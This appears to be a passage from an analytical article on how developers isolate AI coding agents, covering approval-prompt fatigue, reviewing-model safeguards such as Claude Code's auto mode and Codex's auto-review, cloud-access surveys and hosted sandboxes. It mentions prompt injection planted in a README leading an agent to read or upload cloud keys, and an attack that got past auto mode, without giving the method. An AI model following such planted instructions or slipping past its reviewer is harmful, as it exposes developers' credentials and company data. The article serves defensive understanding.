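### Easier ways to avoid approval prompts

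Approval prompts could be a good reason to adopt isolation, because developers dislike them and can turn them off more safely in a sandbox. Willison calls approving every action "a terrible way to work", arguing that it is slow and soon leads to decision fatigue, in which people approve everything without understanding the requests. Brooks writes that developers turn the prompts off so that the agent can finish without interrupting them.

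Neither source gives figures for how common this is. Stack Overflow describes workplace agents as mostly monitored, which suggests that many people at least watch them. But someone can watch an agent's progress without reading each command closely enough to notice that one came from a stranger's README.

Developers tired of permission prompts in Claude Code can turn them off with a single flag, whether or not they have set up the isolated environment that Anthropic tells them to use. Setting up that environment is extra work and doesn't make the agent faster. Prompt fatigue therefore increases the need for isolation without giving developers much reason to set it up.

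Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review have a second model review actions in place of the user, which is a middle option between constant prompts and none. Willison says they appear to work well. They also take far less effort than a microVM, since developers can leave their files, tools and logins where they are.

The two features replace isolation to different extents. In Codex, the reviewing model decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox, and the operating system still restricts everything else. Barbaste and colleagues describe Codex's combination of fixed rules, a reviewing model and an operating-system sandbox as the most extensive safety design among the eleven agents they studied. In Claude Code, auto mode may be the only thing that stops the script from reading the cloud key, unless the user has turned on a sandbox.

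An attacker can still get past these checks, as Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed. A developer can't judge this risk well from experience, because she sees when auto mode blocks a command but probably won't notice when it lets a harmful one through. After a few months without an obvious problem, she may reasonably feel that a virtual machine would add nothing.

### Worried teams still grant access

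Concern about security doesn't reliably lead to tighter limits. In a LocalStack survey described in Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (2026), 79 per cent of respondents said their teams give agents access to cloud environments for development, testing or staging. Respondents' concerns about this access included leaked credentials and production failures.

Only 45 per cent said all their human developers have access to these environments. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least a third of the teams give agents access to systems that some of their developers can't use. LocalStack sells isolated environments for testing cloud software, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem.

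Heavier isolation may also be uncommon because a team that worries about an agent can keep a person involved and let the agent do less, without changing where it runs. In Temporal's survey, 39.5 per cent of respondents named security concerns as an obstacle to truly autonomous agents. Restricting agents this way is sensible while people have time to check the work, but it becomes harder to maintain as the number of agents grows. The median respondent reported about five agents.

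The same survey found that 85.5 per cent trust the accuracy of agents' output at least somewhat. Developers who are used to good results may find it hard to imagine the same agent uploading their keys, though accuracy has little to do with whether an agent will follow an instruction planted through prompt injection.

### Isolation that comes with the product

Heavier isolation is more common if the count includes people who never chose it. Anyone who uses Codex cloud or Claude Code on the web runs the agent on the vendor's machine instead of their own laptop. OpenAI has since extended this arrangement beyond programming. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said on a podcast that ChatGPT Work runs the whole Codex harness in the cloud with a powerful virtual machine, according to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*, a Chinese article about the interview.

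Sottiaux said the main challenge was making a local coding agent efficient enough to run in the cloud for hundreds of millions of users on a $20-a-month plan. These users get a separate machine because OpenAI hosts the product, whether or not they know about prompt injection.

However, Sottiaux called the permissions inside the separate machine very open, and said some users had trained another model there or installed 3D modelling software. He also said OpenAI had connected Codex to its Slack channels and documents so that the agent could record the work of merging Codex into ChatGPT. An agent with similar connections, if compromised by prompt injection, could leak a company's discussions without access to an employee's laptop.

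Use of hosted sandboxes also seems to have grown steeply. Brooks writes that monthly sessions on platforms like E2B rose from 40,000 to roughly 15 million within a year. These figures deserve caution because they are second-hand and because Brooks makes a mistake on the same page, saying that attackers compromised Cline's VS Code extension when the malicious release was of its command-line tool.

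Even if the figure is accurate, it counts sessions, not people. One company's automated product could start thousands of sandboxes a day without any developer moving an agent off their laptop. Many of the sessions may have nothing to do with programming. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI added support for hosted sandboxes to its Agents SDK, one of the customers it presented was LexisNexis, which uses the SDK to draft legal documents. The growth is good evidence that companies building agents for other people see a need for isolation, but weak evidence about developers using Claude Code on their own machines.

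Those developers may get more isolation as their tools start to include it. JetBrains (2026) offers a public preview of Air, an application for running several coding agents at once, in which each agent can work in its own Docker container or Git worktree. The two options protect against very different things. A worktree is a second working copy of the project, which keeps agents from overwriting each other's edits. It doesn't restrict what an agent can read or contact, so the cloud key in the developer's home directory is still exposed.
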